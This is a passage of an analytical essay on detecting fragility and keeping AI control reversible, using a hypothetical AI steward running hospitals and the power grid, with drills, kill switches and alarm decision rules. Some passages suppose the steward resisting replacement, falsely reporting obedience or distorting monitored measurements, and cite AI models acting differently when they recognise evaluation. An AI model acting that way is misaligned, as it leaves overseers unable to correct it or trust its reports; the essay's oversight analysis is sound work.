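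To answer the third question, they used temperatures from ten Italian hives in 2018. Four colonies collapsed, all infested with mites, and six survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the surviving hives too. The table scores how well each indicator told the two groups apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

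| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A falling average did slightly better than either sign of slowing. In the models, a colony shrinks steadily as it nears the critical death rate, so its size alone is informative. With only ten colonies, though, a score of 0.66 could easily be luck. Proverbio and colleagues note that a beekeeper might still find an imperfect alert useful if it came a month early and prompted a cheap precaution.

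### Collapses without warning, and warnings without collapse

Many collapses involve no gradual loss of stability. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the examples of a forest that burns in a megafire and a coral reef that bleaches in one heatwave. A run of ordinary bad luck can also make a stable system collapse. And if conditions change faster than a system can adjust, it may fail even though it could have coped with the same change made slowly. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory of slowing recovery assumes small disturbances around a stable state, which describes neither case well. Under a steward, a faulty update that reaches every hospital overnight would be a sudden shock, so slower recovery would give no warning of it.

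Some systems even recover faster as they approach collapse. This can happen when the range of safe conditions narrows, like a valley whose sides get steeper as they close in. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore advise analysts to test for a change in either direction unless a model of the system predicts the direction.

Measuring the wrong variable can hide a real signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that this can happen when the measured quantity mixes the failing part of a system with stable parts. Suppose the failing part starts with a variance of 1 and the stable parts add 10. If the variance of the failing part quadruples, the total rises from 11 to 14, only 27 per cent. The signal becomes clear only very near the tipping point, so a flat record doesn't show that a system is safe.

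The time available can also shrink when one system drives another. Ashwin and colleagues modelled a slow system whose collapse pushes a faster one past its own tipping point. Analysts could often foresee the first collapse, but they had warning of the second only for about as long as the first took to unfold. If fuel supplies declined for ten years and the grid then collapsed over two days, the hospitals might have two days' warning.

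The opposite mistake is to see slowing where nothing is about to tip. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) proves that a stable system can produce all the standard signals if its parts affect one another unequally. Suppose the hospitals have one queue for emergencies and another for routine surgery. An excess in either would halve every day by itself, and the daily shocks to the two queues are independent and equally large. If hospitals start postponing one operation for each excess emergency patient, the variance of the surgery queue more than triples and its autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Every excess still dies away, so the hospitals are no closer to a permanent collapse, although the surges can do harm.

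Troude and colleagues found evidence of this behaviour in recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. They also show that these misleading signals appear before real tipping points and can make a system look closer to one than it is. Ocean scientists face this problem with the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. Fang and colleagues describe rising autocorrelation and variance in records from 1900 to 2020 as a robust warning that the currents could collapse, but Troude and colleagues think it remains unclear whether a tipping point is near. The statistics alone can't settle this dispute, though the stakes may justify precautions either way.

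### Records that might qualify in the example country

The first two of Proverbio and colleagues' questions rule out most of the records that a government keeps.

| Record | Could it tip in a way that slows recovery? | Could analysts detect the slowing? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to restore power after local faults | Yes, if unrepaired faults overload the remaining lines | Yes, if there are hundreds of faults a year |
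| Days for hospital queues to return to normal after a surge | Yes, if waiting makes patients sicker | Probably, from daily counts |
| Yearly death rate | Unclear | No, because each window would take over a century |
| Parliament's control of the budget | Probably not, because one vote could end it | No, because elections are too rare |

Nobody can yet answer the third question for power cuts or hospital queues under a steward. Researchers could start by checking old records to see whether recovery slowed more at hospitals that were later overwhelmed than at similar hospitals that coped. Even if it did, they would also need to know how rare collapse is to estimate how often an alarm would be false.

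Analysts should still begin by counting the reserves they can count directly, such as the spare transformers. Recovery times are more useful for weaknesses that nobody thought to count, such as crews who have forgotten how to work together.

### What a steward's smoothing would hide

The method needs disturbances, and a good steward would remove as many as it could. It might send ambulances to quieter hospitals before a queue formed, or shift electricity demand seconds after a power station failed. This would help patients and households but leave analysts with fewer fluctuations to study.

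Suppose the steward cancels 90 per cent of every shock to the hospital queues while staff cuts raise φ from 0.5 to 0.9. The smaller shocks divide the variance by 100, which far outweighs the fourfold rise from slower recovery, so the queues would fluctuate much less than before the handover. With perfect measurements, the autocorrelation would still rise, showing that recovery had slowed. But if counting errors have a tenth of the variance of the original shocks, the recorded autocorrelation would fall from 0.47 to 0.31, because most of the remaining variation would be counting error. Variance and autocorrelation would then both fall, which normally indicates faster recovery, while the hospitals became more fragile.

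The steward could also speed up recovery directly. If the hospitals had a φ of 1.1 without the steward, any excess would grow until they collapsed. A steward that removed another 80 per cent of the excess each day would bring the recorded φ down to 0.3, which looks very healthy. Nobody could tell from the queues that the country now depended on the steward's corrections.

Bees do something similar when they hold a hive near 35 °C in summer. In four of the ten Italian hives, the temperature stayed steady for at least part of August to October while the number of bees fell. Two of those colonies later collapsed and two survived. Proverbio and colleagues recommend measuring the colony's strength directly where possible.

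For a steward, the equivalent is to measure how much it has to correct. To hold the recorded φ at 0.3 while the underlying φ rose from 0.5 to 1.1, it would have to increase its daily correction from 20 to 80 per cent of the excess. This increase would show up in the number of ambulances it diverted and staff it called in. The steward might also make more corrections because it had become better at finding useful ones, so a rise would justify investigation but wouldn't prove fragility. Analysts should take the figures from ambulance crews and payrolls, since the steward's own logs could be wrong in the same way as its decisions.

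### Causing small shocks on purpose

Hospitals could also create a small disturbance and time the recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend this kind of test where feasible, because variance also rises when shocks get bigger, for example if heatwaves become more severe. The speed of recovery from a known shock measures stability more directly. Dakos and colleagues cite experiments with lasers, chemical reactions and plankton in which recovery slowed before a transition.

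Deliberate shocks are also efficient. In the simple model, a shock k times the size of an ordinary day's disturbance gives as much information about φ as k² ordinary days. One shock five times the usual size therefore gives as much information as 25 ordinary days, and five such shocks give about as much as a 126-day window.

In the example country, one district could postpone a fixed number of non-urgent operations, once with the steward's corrections on and once with them off, and count the days each time until half the resulting backlog had gone. If that took a day with the corrections and a week without them, the difference would measure how much the district relied on the steward. The test would also help with the misleading signals that Troude and colleagues describe. If the emergency queue stayed normal and the surgery backlog still halved in a day, the surgery queue would not have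 lost its own ability to recover.

These tests can cause harm and miss weaknesses. Postponing operations harms some patients slightly, and a shock to a system already close to tipping could cause the collapse the test was meant to prevent. The district should therefore start with very small shocks and stop if recovery is slower than expected. The district may also recover only because its neighbours have spare beds, which they wouldn't have in a national emergency. A one-day backlog also wouldn't show whether people could run the hospitals without the steward for weeks. Testing that would take a full withdrawal exercise.

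A slow recovery is worth knowing about even if no tipping point exists. Suppose two surges of patients arrive a week apart. With a daily φ of 0.5, less than 1 per cent of the first backlog is left when the second surge arrives, compared with nearly half when φ is 0.9.

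## Testing whether control can be taken back

Small shocks can't show whether the country could dismiss the steward. Suppose the charter lets parliament do so on 90 days' notice, but hospitals would need 15 months to get human staff ready. Dismissing the steward would be legal, but it would leave the hospitals with no one able to run them for a year.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem in organisations. They say an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut down an AI system but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

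Until somebody has tried it, a written plan for taking over is only slightly better evidence than a legal right to take over. If a handover has ten steps and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of working the first time, the chance that all ten work is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Practice would reveal the faulty steps while the steward could still resume control.

### What to measure

The table lists five reversibility indicators for the example country's hospitals.

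| What to measure | How to test it | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a reversal | The health minister gives the order in a drill | The order takes effect only if the steward or its developer agrees |
| How long it takes | Staff time each step and estimate those too long to run | The total grows from one drill to the next |
| What it costs | Auditors add up training, equipment and extra staff | Parliament could not pay without the steward's consent |
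| What stops working meanwhile | One district works without the steward for a week | Emergency care fails |
| Whether a replacement exists | The replacement does the real work during that week | It can't work without the steward's records or forecasts |

American politicians disagree about who should have the power to order a shutdown. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes two bills. One would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and the other would leave that power with the companies. California's governor has told state officials to promote a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

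A reversal takes as long as its longest chain of steps. If the legal handover takes one month, and hospitals then need five months to move patient records and 14 months to train staff, with both done at the same time, the reversal takes 15 months, and moving the records faster would not shorten it.

The replacement could be people or another AI system. A second system would protect the country against the failure of one developer, but not against a loss of AI in general. There may also be few developers to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

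The same paper describes a reversal that worked. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. It later started hiring again, admitting that it had gone too far. It could do so because plenty of people outside Klarna could still do the work. A country whose hospitals had all handed control to one steward could hire such people only from abroad.

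### Stopping a system and living without it

AI developers are getting better at stopping their systems quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software checks whether a job still has permission each time it requests output from a model. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

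The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet. Stan reports that a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. That is over 250 times the 35-second limit OpenAI announced less than two months later.

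Stopping a steward, even instantly, is only the first step in taking back control. Hardly anyone outside the company depends on a research job, so refusing all requests is a safe response to a fault. If the example country's steward stopped this way, 200 hospitals would have no system to set doses. A steward therefore needs a stop control that hands each task to somebody or something else, for example by holding the last safe dose until a doctor takes over.

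Stopping a system may also leave its effects in place. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, other people and machines may already have acted on its output. If the steward had ordered the wrong drug for every hospital, the deliveries would continue after the halt unless somebody cancelled them. Spare copies of the system keep services running when one copy fails, but they also make it harder to stop every copy.

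### Dependence that people can still repair

In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that AI safety research has neglected dependence as a risk in its own right, which a service disruption or an international conflict could suddenly expose. They call it "AI lock-in", but they mainly describe dependence and the erosion of skills, both of which people may be able to repair.

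Sienicki and Sienicki count dependence as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. If the example country's hospitals need 15 months to manage without the steward, but parliament can still fund the training and make sure it happens, the country is dependent but can repair its position. If instead the hospitals could switch to human operation in a week, but only a council chosen by the steward could give the order, the country would hardly be dependent, yet its people might have lost their influence permanently.

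Dependence can still lead to permanent loss. If reversal becomes more expensive every year, each parliament has a stronger reason to leave it to the next one. Actual spending on repairs is a useful check, since a parliament can announce a training programme every year without training anyone.

Repair also takes longer than some emergencies allow. If people want to dismiss the steward because they no longer trust it, they can't rely on it to treat patients while doctors retrain. They therefore need to know how they would manage without it next week.

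### When AI disappears without warning

In spring 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks after the privacy regulator intervened. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, who kept their access, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, code reviews, discussions and other ways of sharing knowledge increased by 9.6 per cent.

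These averages include developers who never used ChatGPT, which was only about four months old when the ban began. If a quarter of all the developers had been using it, and the ban affected nobody else, a 6.4 per cent fall overall would mean a fall of about 26 per cent among users. The data cover only public projects. Some developers may have switched to other AI systems or got around the ban, though Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that this affected their results.

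An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which Bonabi and colleagues summarise, compared the four days before the ban with its first four days. It found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work, and less experienced developers improved. Bonabi and colleagues, however, found that less experienced developers' output benefited most from ChatGPT. The two studies differ in more than length, but software projects take weeks, so a four-day drill could easily miss a real loss.

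*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without language models and record each moment when they wanted one. Participants put some tasks off until the study was over, gave up on others, and accepted lower standards in their writing. They often underestimated how long work would take. Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a burden, although two who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

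People also said they understood their work better and felt that it was more their own. Oh et al. interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, rather than as proof of lost skill. With ten volunteers and no comparison group, the study can't show how common any of this is. It may also understate the disruption, because people could postpone difficult work or choose a convenient week, which emergency wards could not do. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

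People who lose AI unexpectedly may do worse than people who never had it. In a laboratory experiment in 2026, 71 American students did timed reasoning and writing tasks. Some had no AI, some had ChatGPT throughout, and some expected ChatGPT but then learned it was unavailable. The students who lost it wrote less and worked more slowly than those who had never expected it. The researchers then offered everyone help from an "advanced AI model" that secretly gave wrong answers, and the students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to accept them. The results are preliminary, and each group had only about 24 people. If they hold up, examiners should keep testing hospital staff after the steward comes back, when staff may be least likely to question it.

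Unplanned outages are becoming more common for some AI services. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports figures from Ookla, a company that collects complaints about online services. Ookla counted the days on which complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times that service's median. Across four services, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two. ChatGPT's typical daily number of complaints nearly halved between April 2025 and April 2026. The count measures complaints rather than hours of lost service, and part of the rise probably comes from Claude's rapid growth in users. Still, organisations could learn a good deal from each outage if they recorded which work stopped and how staff coped.

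### Cutting military bases off from the grid

The US military disconnects whole bases from the power grid to see whether they can operate without it. MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* reports that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has run these exercises at 33 sites since 2018, for up to 15 hours each, affecting over 800,000 people. The law now requires each military department to run at least five a year until 2032, according to the U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*.

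The exercises revealed faults that would have been hard to find on paper. Backup batteries ran down unexpectedly, which cut off phones and computers. Some generators failed because nobody had serviced or refuelled them, and others powered only part of a building when staff had assumed they powered all of it. Emergency circuits often left out the air conditioning, so computer rooms overheated and the equipment shut down. In one hangar, water pressure dropped just as a switch reset, and the fire-suppression system covered the hangar in foam.

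In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD's "Black-Start" Exercises Explore What Happens When Utilities Go Dark*, a senior defence official says the most important lesson may have been how much events differed from what leaders, including him, had expected. He put the cost of each exercise at $250,000 to $500,000. An exercise affects about 24,000 people at an average site, so it costs roughly $10 to $20 per person, not counting those people's own losses.

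There is less evidence that the exercises improve results in real outages. The U.S. Army's *Cutting the Cord to Test Energy Resilience* describes a base that ran on generators for two hours in a planned test in October 2019. Less than a month later, the base had two real power cuts, and its backup system worked as designed. But the cuts affected only part of the base, mainly training ranges, and the system might have worked without the test.

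A base has an easier task than a country with an AI steward, because it mostly needs generators to start, while the country would need people to take over skilled work. A 15-hour exercise can reveal a flat battery, but not whether doctors would be exhausted after three weeks or suppliers would still be getting paid. Overseers of a steward would need some longer exercises, even if only a few hospitals took part.

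### When restoration takes longer every year

Suppose the example country runs a drill every year in which one district's hospitals work without the steward for a week. Examiners time each step of the transfer to staff, count the posts that no qualified person could fill, and estimate how long training would take nationwide to restore care to the standard it had when the steward took over. If they used the current standard, the estimate would rise whenever the steward improved care, even if staff had lost no skill.

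The country also keeps an older, simpler AI system in reserve. It could run the hospitals for 36 months before new drugs and equipment made it unsafe, so human staff have to be ready within 36 months of the steward's dismissal.

| Drill | Months to restore human operation | Hospital deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 11 | 19 |
| Year 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Year 4 (projected) | 21 | 17 |
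| Year 5 (projected) | 28 | 16 |
| Year 6 (projected) | 39 | 15 |

The time rose from 8 to 15 months over two years, so the average growth factor is √(15/8), or about 1.37 a year. At that rate, the number of years from the third drill until the estimate reaches 36 months is

> ln(36/15) / ln(1.37) ≈ 2.8

The death rate has fallen every year and may keep falling after the limit has passed. Someone who looked only at deaths would see no reason to act, even though the drills show that the country is losing its ability to take back control.

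Three drills are not enough to show whether the time is growing by a constant percentage or by a fixed amount each year. If it grew by a fixed 3.5 months a year, it would take six years to reach the limit. The third estimate could also be wrong. The limit would be 4.2 years away if the true figure were 13 months, and 2.0 years away if it were 17. The breakdown by steps should help show which kind of growth is more likely. If training accounts for nearly all the growth and the number of doctors able to teach is falling, growth by a constant or rising percentage is more plausible than growth by a fixed number of months.

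If it takes two years to bring back enough unaided practice to stop the growth, parliament has to start within about nine months of the third drill. It can't wait a year for a fourth drill to confirm the trend.

### Drills that put fewer people at risk

Switching off essential services can hurt people. In April 2019, Fort Bragg in North Carolina cut its own power for half a day without warning. Officials apologised for causing concern (Army Times, 2019). The base's hospital kept its power, but *Fort Bragg cut power for thousands to test ‘real-world reactions’* (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 2019) reports that it ran at reduced capability and rescheduled that morning's clinic appointments. Residents could later claim compensation for spoiled food (Military Times, 2019). Officials said the exercise had shown how dependent the community was.

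Exercises can be gentler and still come as a surprise. *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* (Steber, 2026) describes an eight-hour blackout exercise in Georgia in April 2026. For a year beforehand, the organisers had tested one circuit a month at each of two sites and repaired the faulty generators they found. Staff knew the month of the full exercise but not the day. More than 15 evaluators watched how people responded, and power returned to the hospital, schools and housing during the day. The exercise had no pass mark, because its aim was to find weaknesses and make the case for money to fix them. The lack of a pass mark probably made people more willing to let things go wrong in front of an evaluator.

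Hospitals in the example country could likewise start with one service at a time. In a shadow drill, doctors would make every decision before seeing the steward's decision, but patients would receive the treatment the steward chose. This drill is safe, but it doesn't test whether doctors can carry out their decisions. In a standby drill, doctors would treat the patients and the steward would intervene only to prevent serious harm. Staff might take less care if they expected the steward to catch their mistakes, so examiners should record how often it intervened.

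A more thorough design would keep one region under human operation all the time. Suppose the region has 5 per cent of the country's 15,000 hospital doctors, or 750. If each could train one colleague a year, and those colleagues then trained others at the same rate, the country would have 1,500 doctors able to work unaided after one year and 3,000 after two, enough to keep emergency care going nationally. The region would also provide a comparison group, which is missing when a steward serves everyone.

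The test could lead to many more deaths. If the region treats 50,000 patients a year and 20 in every 1,000 die, compared with 18 under the steward, that is about 100 extra deaths a year. It would be unfair to make the same region bear this indefinitely, and patients who knew about it would try to get treated elsewhere. If the sickest left, the doctors would practise only on easier cases. The country could move the test to a different region every few years or keep the steward on standby there, though either change would make the test less realistic.

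A region can also seem more independent than it is. Besides borrowing its neighbours' spare beds, it may rely on the steward for drug deliveries and electricity, so its hospitals should sometimes also practise without the steward's help in supplying them.

### Whether people need to control the steward

This testing might seem unnecessary if people can get what they want without controlling the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. A shepherd whose dog herds the flock has meaningful control of the flock without commanding each sheep. By the same reasoning, people could control their health care without deciding how the steward provides it.

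The paper gives four conditions for control, and a steward could fail any of them while its hospitals performed well:

- **People can change their goals.** Parliament could move 2 per cent of hospital spending from surgery to mental health, against the steward's advice, and see whether the wards changed.
- **They can observe, decide and act.** Parliament would need figures from hospitals and patients, because a steward that ignored the order could also report that it had obeyed.
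- **They have enough capacity to deal with disruptions.** A country that needs 15 months to replace the steward may cope with a gradual change, but not with a sudden failure unless it has a reserve system.
- **The systems they rely on have sufficiently similar goals.** A steward that cared only about death rates might neglect pain, privacy or patients' wishes.

The definition also excludes goals that would be achieved whatever anyone did. People don't control the sunrise, even though they want it and reliably get it. If the steward would have improved health care in the same way however parliament voted, good health care is no evidence that parliament is in control. The request in the spending test should therefore be for something the steward would not have done anyway.

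The argument is persuasive for everyday decisions, and it would spare people from supervising thousands of choices that the steward makes better. It is much weaker when only the steward can deliver what people want, because their control then lasts only as long as the steward cooperates. A steward might accept a 2 per cent change in spending and still resist being replaced. Only a withdrawal drill tests whether it would resist. Even a successful drill is imperfect evidence, because a steward that expected to be back in charge within a week would have little reason to resist.

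## Setting alarms and deciding what they trigger

If a hospital can't treat patients during a withdrawal drill, overseers know they have to act. Most other indicators are weaker evidence of danger. A rise in near misses or slower recovery from shocks may or may not precede a disaster, so overseers have to decide how strong a signal must be to justify each response.

### How often an alarm is right

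Suppose engineers in the example country build an alarm for blackouts lasting weeks. Call a year dangerous if such a blackout will happen unless somebody intervenes, and suppose that 1 per cent of years are dangerous. The alarm sounds in 90 per cent of dangerous years and 5 per cent of safe ones. When it sounds, the probability that the year is dangerous is

> (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15 per cent

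The figure is low because safe years are 99 times as common as dangerous ones. In 1,000 years there would be about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones. An alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of danger from 1 to 15 per cent, and a year without one lowers it to about 0.1 per cent.

Road forecasters have the same difficulty. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (Yi and Seo, 2026) uses data from weather stations on South Korean expressways, where the road surface was at or below freezing 27 per cent of the time. Only 1.5 per cent of those observations recorded ice, so an alarm based on temperature alone would nearly always be wrong. Adding data on the surrounding weather cut false alarms by 62 to 67 per cent for forecasts three and six hours ahead. If engineers could cut the blackout alarm's false alarms by as much without missing more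 dangerous years, about a third of its alarms would be right.

A second alarm also helps. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability of danger when both sound is 77 per cent. The second alarm adds little if both depend on the same faulty sensors. Overseers cannot just keep adding alarms and respond whenever any of them sounds, because with 20 independent alarms of this quality, at least one would sound in 64 per cent of safe years.

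All these results depend on the assumption that 1 per cent of years are dangerous.

| Share of years that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |

A short record without blackouts can't establish that share, so engineers should show decision-makers the whole plausible range.

### When acting is worth the cost

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify action if the action is cheap enough. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, uses a decision rule that it traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Acting costs C whether or not the harm was coming. Not acting costs nothing if the year is safe and L if it isn't, where L is the loss that acting would have avoided. If p is the probability of harm, the expected loss from not acting is p × L, so acting is worthwhile when

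> p > C / L

Suppose a long blackout would cost the example country $10 billion, and that each of these responses would prevent it.

| Response | Cost | Worthwhile if p is above | No alarm yet (1%) | One alarm (15%) | Two independent alarms (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and repair spare transformers | $1 million | 0.01% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reopen reserve power stations | $200 million | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
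| Take the grid away from the steward | $5 billion | 50% | No | No | Yes |

The inspection is worthwhile even when the alarm is silent, so the country should do it every year. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) make the same point about climate tipping points in *From trends to optimized forecasts*. Nobody needs an early warning system to justify an action that has benefits and no costs. This alarm is useful by itself only for responses that cost between about 0.1 and 15 per cent of the loss they would avoid.

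L has to be the loss that the precaution would avoid, which may be less than the whole loss. If reopening the reserve stations prevented only 60 per cent of the damage, it would be worthwhile when the probability of the damage was above 3.3 per cent, instead of 2 per cent. L also has to be finite. If the permanent loss of self-government is treated as infinitely bad, the rule justifies every precaution against it, however small the probability, including precautions that contradict each other. It is more useful to ask how much people would give up to avoid that loss. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control over AI a national security priority. By the rule above, a 5 per cent chance justifies any precaution that costs less than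 a twentieth of the loss it would avoid.

### Choosing how sensitive to make an alarm

Engineers can usually catch more dangerous years by accepting more false alarms. A common method is to choose the setting closest to a perfect alarm, which would catch every dangerous year and never sound in a safe one. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) calls this a rational choice, but acknowledges that the best setting depends on how much weight people give to missed dangerous years and to false alarms.

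The table compares three settings for the blackout alarm by their average yearly cost in millions of dollars. This includes the cost of responding to every alarm and the expected cost of the blackouts the alarm misses.

| Setting | Dangerous years caught | False alarms in safe years | Response costs $20 million | Response costs $200 million | Response costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 40 | 42 | 62 |
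| Medium | 90% | 5% | 11 | 22 | 127 |
| Sensitive | 98% | 20% | 6 | 44 | 418 |
| No alarm | – | – | 20 (always act) | 100 (never act) | 100 (never act) |

The medium setting is closest to perfect, but it is the cheapest only for the $200 million response. For the $2 billion response, acting on its alarms would cost more than having no alarm. The country should therefore set several thresholds for the same measurement, with low ones for cheap responses and high ones for expensive responses. Du Plessis and colleagues similarly recommend a "dashboard" of warnings for decision-makers with different costs and deadlines.

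### Warnings that can be checked in time

A warning that the grid will fail some day can never be proved wrong, so nobody can measure how good such warnings are. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that each forecast should cover a fixed period, such as the next five years. Agreeing on a response before an alarm sounds saves time. Suppose an alarm sounds four years before the point of no return. If parliament debates for 18 months and the work takes three years, the country finishes six months too late. If parliament had already agreed on the response and needed only a month to confirm the alarm, the country would finish with 11 months to spare.

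A late response may sometimes still work. Some physical systems can cross a threshold briefly without collapsing if people reverse the pressure fast enough. Planning on this would be reckless, but it is a reason not to give up when a deadline has passed.

To estimate an alarm's false alarm rate, researchers have to test it on systems that stayed stable as well as on systems that collapsed. An alarm that sounded before nine out of ten historical collapses is worthless if it also sounded in nine out of ten places where nothing happened. Du Plessis and colleagues describe judging an alarm only by past collapses as a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses how often collapses follow warnings with how often warnings precede collapses. For a steward, the first estimates would have to come from simulations and from services run by people, so overseers should publish every alarm and what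 followed it.

Du Plessis and colleagues say that to use a warning well, a decision-maker needs to know the possible futures, the available actions, and the costs and benefits of each. Engineers can estimate all of these for next year's blackout risk. But a decision-maker can't put a credible figure on L for a charter that might fix a country's form of government for a century, so in that case the rule is better for comparing precautions than for producing an exact threshold.

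### Who produces the data

If the steward supplied the blackout alarm's data, and those data looked normal in every dangerous year, the alarm would never sound in a dangerous year. The probability of danger in a silent year would then be about 1 per cent, the same as with no alarm and ten times the 0.1 per cent that overseers believed.

This could happen without any attempt to deceive. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that most datasets have been averaged, smoothed and had their gaps filled before analysis, and that each step can change the statistics used for warnings. If the steward's software filled in missing meter readings with the usual demand for that hour, the record would show normal demand during a power cut that disconnected the meters. Analysts can check for this by processing the raw data in several reasonable ways. If the warning appears or disappears depending on the method,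 they should treat both results with suspicion.

A steward could also distort the measurements deliberately. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe tests in which AI models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being evaluated. A steward that knew which measurements the alarm used might likewise take care over those and neglect the rest.

People have done serious damage by controlling evidence. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the makers of leaded petrol had a virtual monopoly on research into its effects from the mid-1920s until the 1970s, so regulators had little independent evidence. The industry also claimed that "normal" levels of lead in people's blood were natural and therefore safe. That claim is hard to refute once almost everyone has been exposed and nobody has earlier measurements.

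A steward's overseers therefore need their own data. An independent office could put its own meters at a random sample of substations, interview nurses and repair crews, and compare the results with the steward's data. A large discrepancy should itself count as an alarm. The office's budget must not depend on the steward's approval.

The office also needs a sealed baseline, a set of measurements from before the handover that nobody can quietly revise. It would include doctors' unaided scores, the number of spare transformers, the time needed to restore human control, and the methods used to measure each. Courts, universities and a foreign statistical office could each hold a copy. The office could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed it. The hash can't show that the original measurements were correct, so several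 teams should check them before the office seals the baseline.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Besides deciding whether to act on a warning, a country has to decide whether to hand over power in a way that would still allow it to act. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year developed the economics of such choices. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a country could turn into farmland. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but nobody yet knows how valuable the forest's species are. If the country waits and learns that they are worth little, it can still clear the forest, whereas clearing it first would lose the species for good. Quasi-option value is the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision.

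The same reasoning applies to a steward that has a 90 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being bad. Suppose an irrevocable handover gains the country 10 units in each of two periods if the steward is good, but gains 10 in the first and loses 100 in the second if it is bad. A reversible handover gains only 6 in the first period, because the country pays for trained staff and reserve systems. In the second period, the country can hand over fully or dismiss the steward and get 0.

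| Choice in the first period | If good (90%) | If bad (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable handover | 10 + 10 | 10 − 100 | 9 |
| Reversible, country learns nothing | 6 + 0 | 6 + 0 | 6 |
| Reversible, country learns everything | 6 + 10 | 6 + 0 | 15 |

If the country learns nothing about the steward, a full handover in the second period has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so it does better to dismiss the steward. It has then given up some value to keep its choice open without the information to choose well, and the reversible handover is worth 6, compared with 9 for the irrevocable one. If the country learns everything, it keeps a good steward and dismisses a bad one, and the reversible handover is worth 15, compared with 9 for the irrevocable one.

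Real indicators would be somewhere in between. Suppose they catch a share h of bad stewards and never give a false alarm. Compared with an irrevocable handover, the reversible one costs 4 units in the first period and saves an expected 0.1 × 100 × h in the second. It pays if

> 10h ≥ 4, so h ≥ 40 per cent

False alarms raise this requirement because the country dismisses a good steward and loses 10 each time one occurs. If the indicators wrongly flag 5 per cent of good stewards, they have to flag at least 44.5 per cent of bad ones. If they wrongly flag 20 per cent, they have to flag at least 58 per cent. These standards are modest compared with the blackout alarm, but nobody knows whether indicators for a steward could meet them.

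The OECD would put the quasi-option value here at 6, the difference between 15 and the best the country could do by deciding everything at once. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures the value of information to a country that has not yet committed, which is 15 − 6, or 9. The same information is worth nothing to a country that has given up its options.

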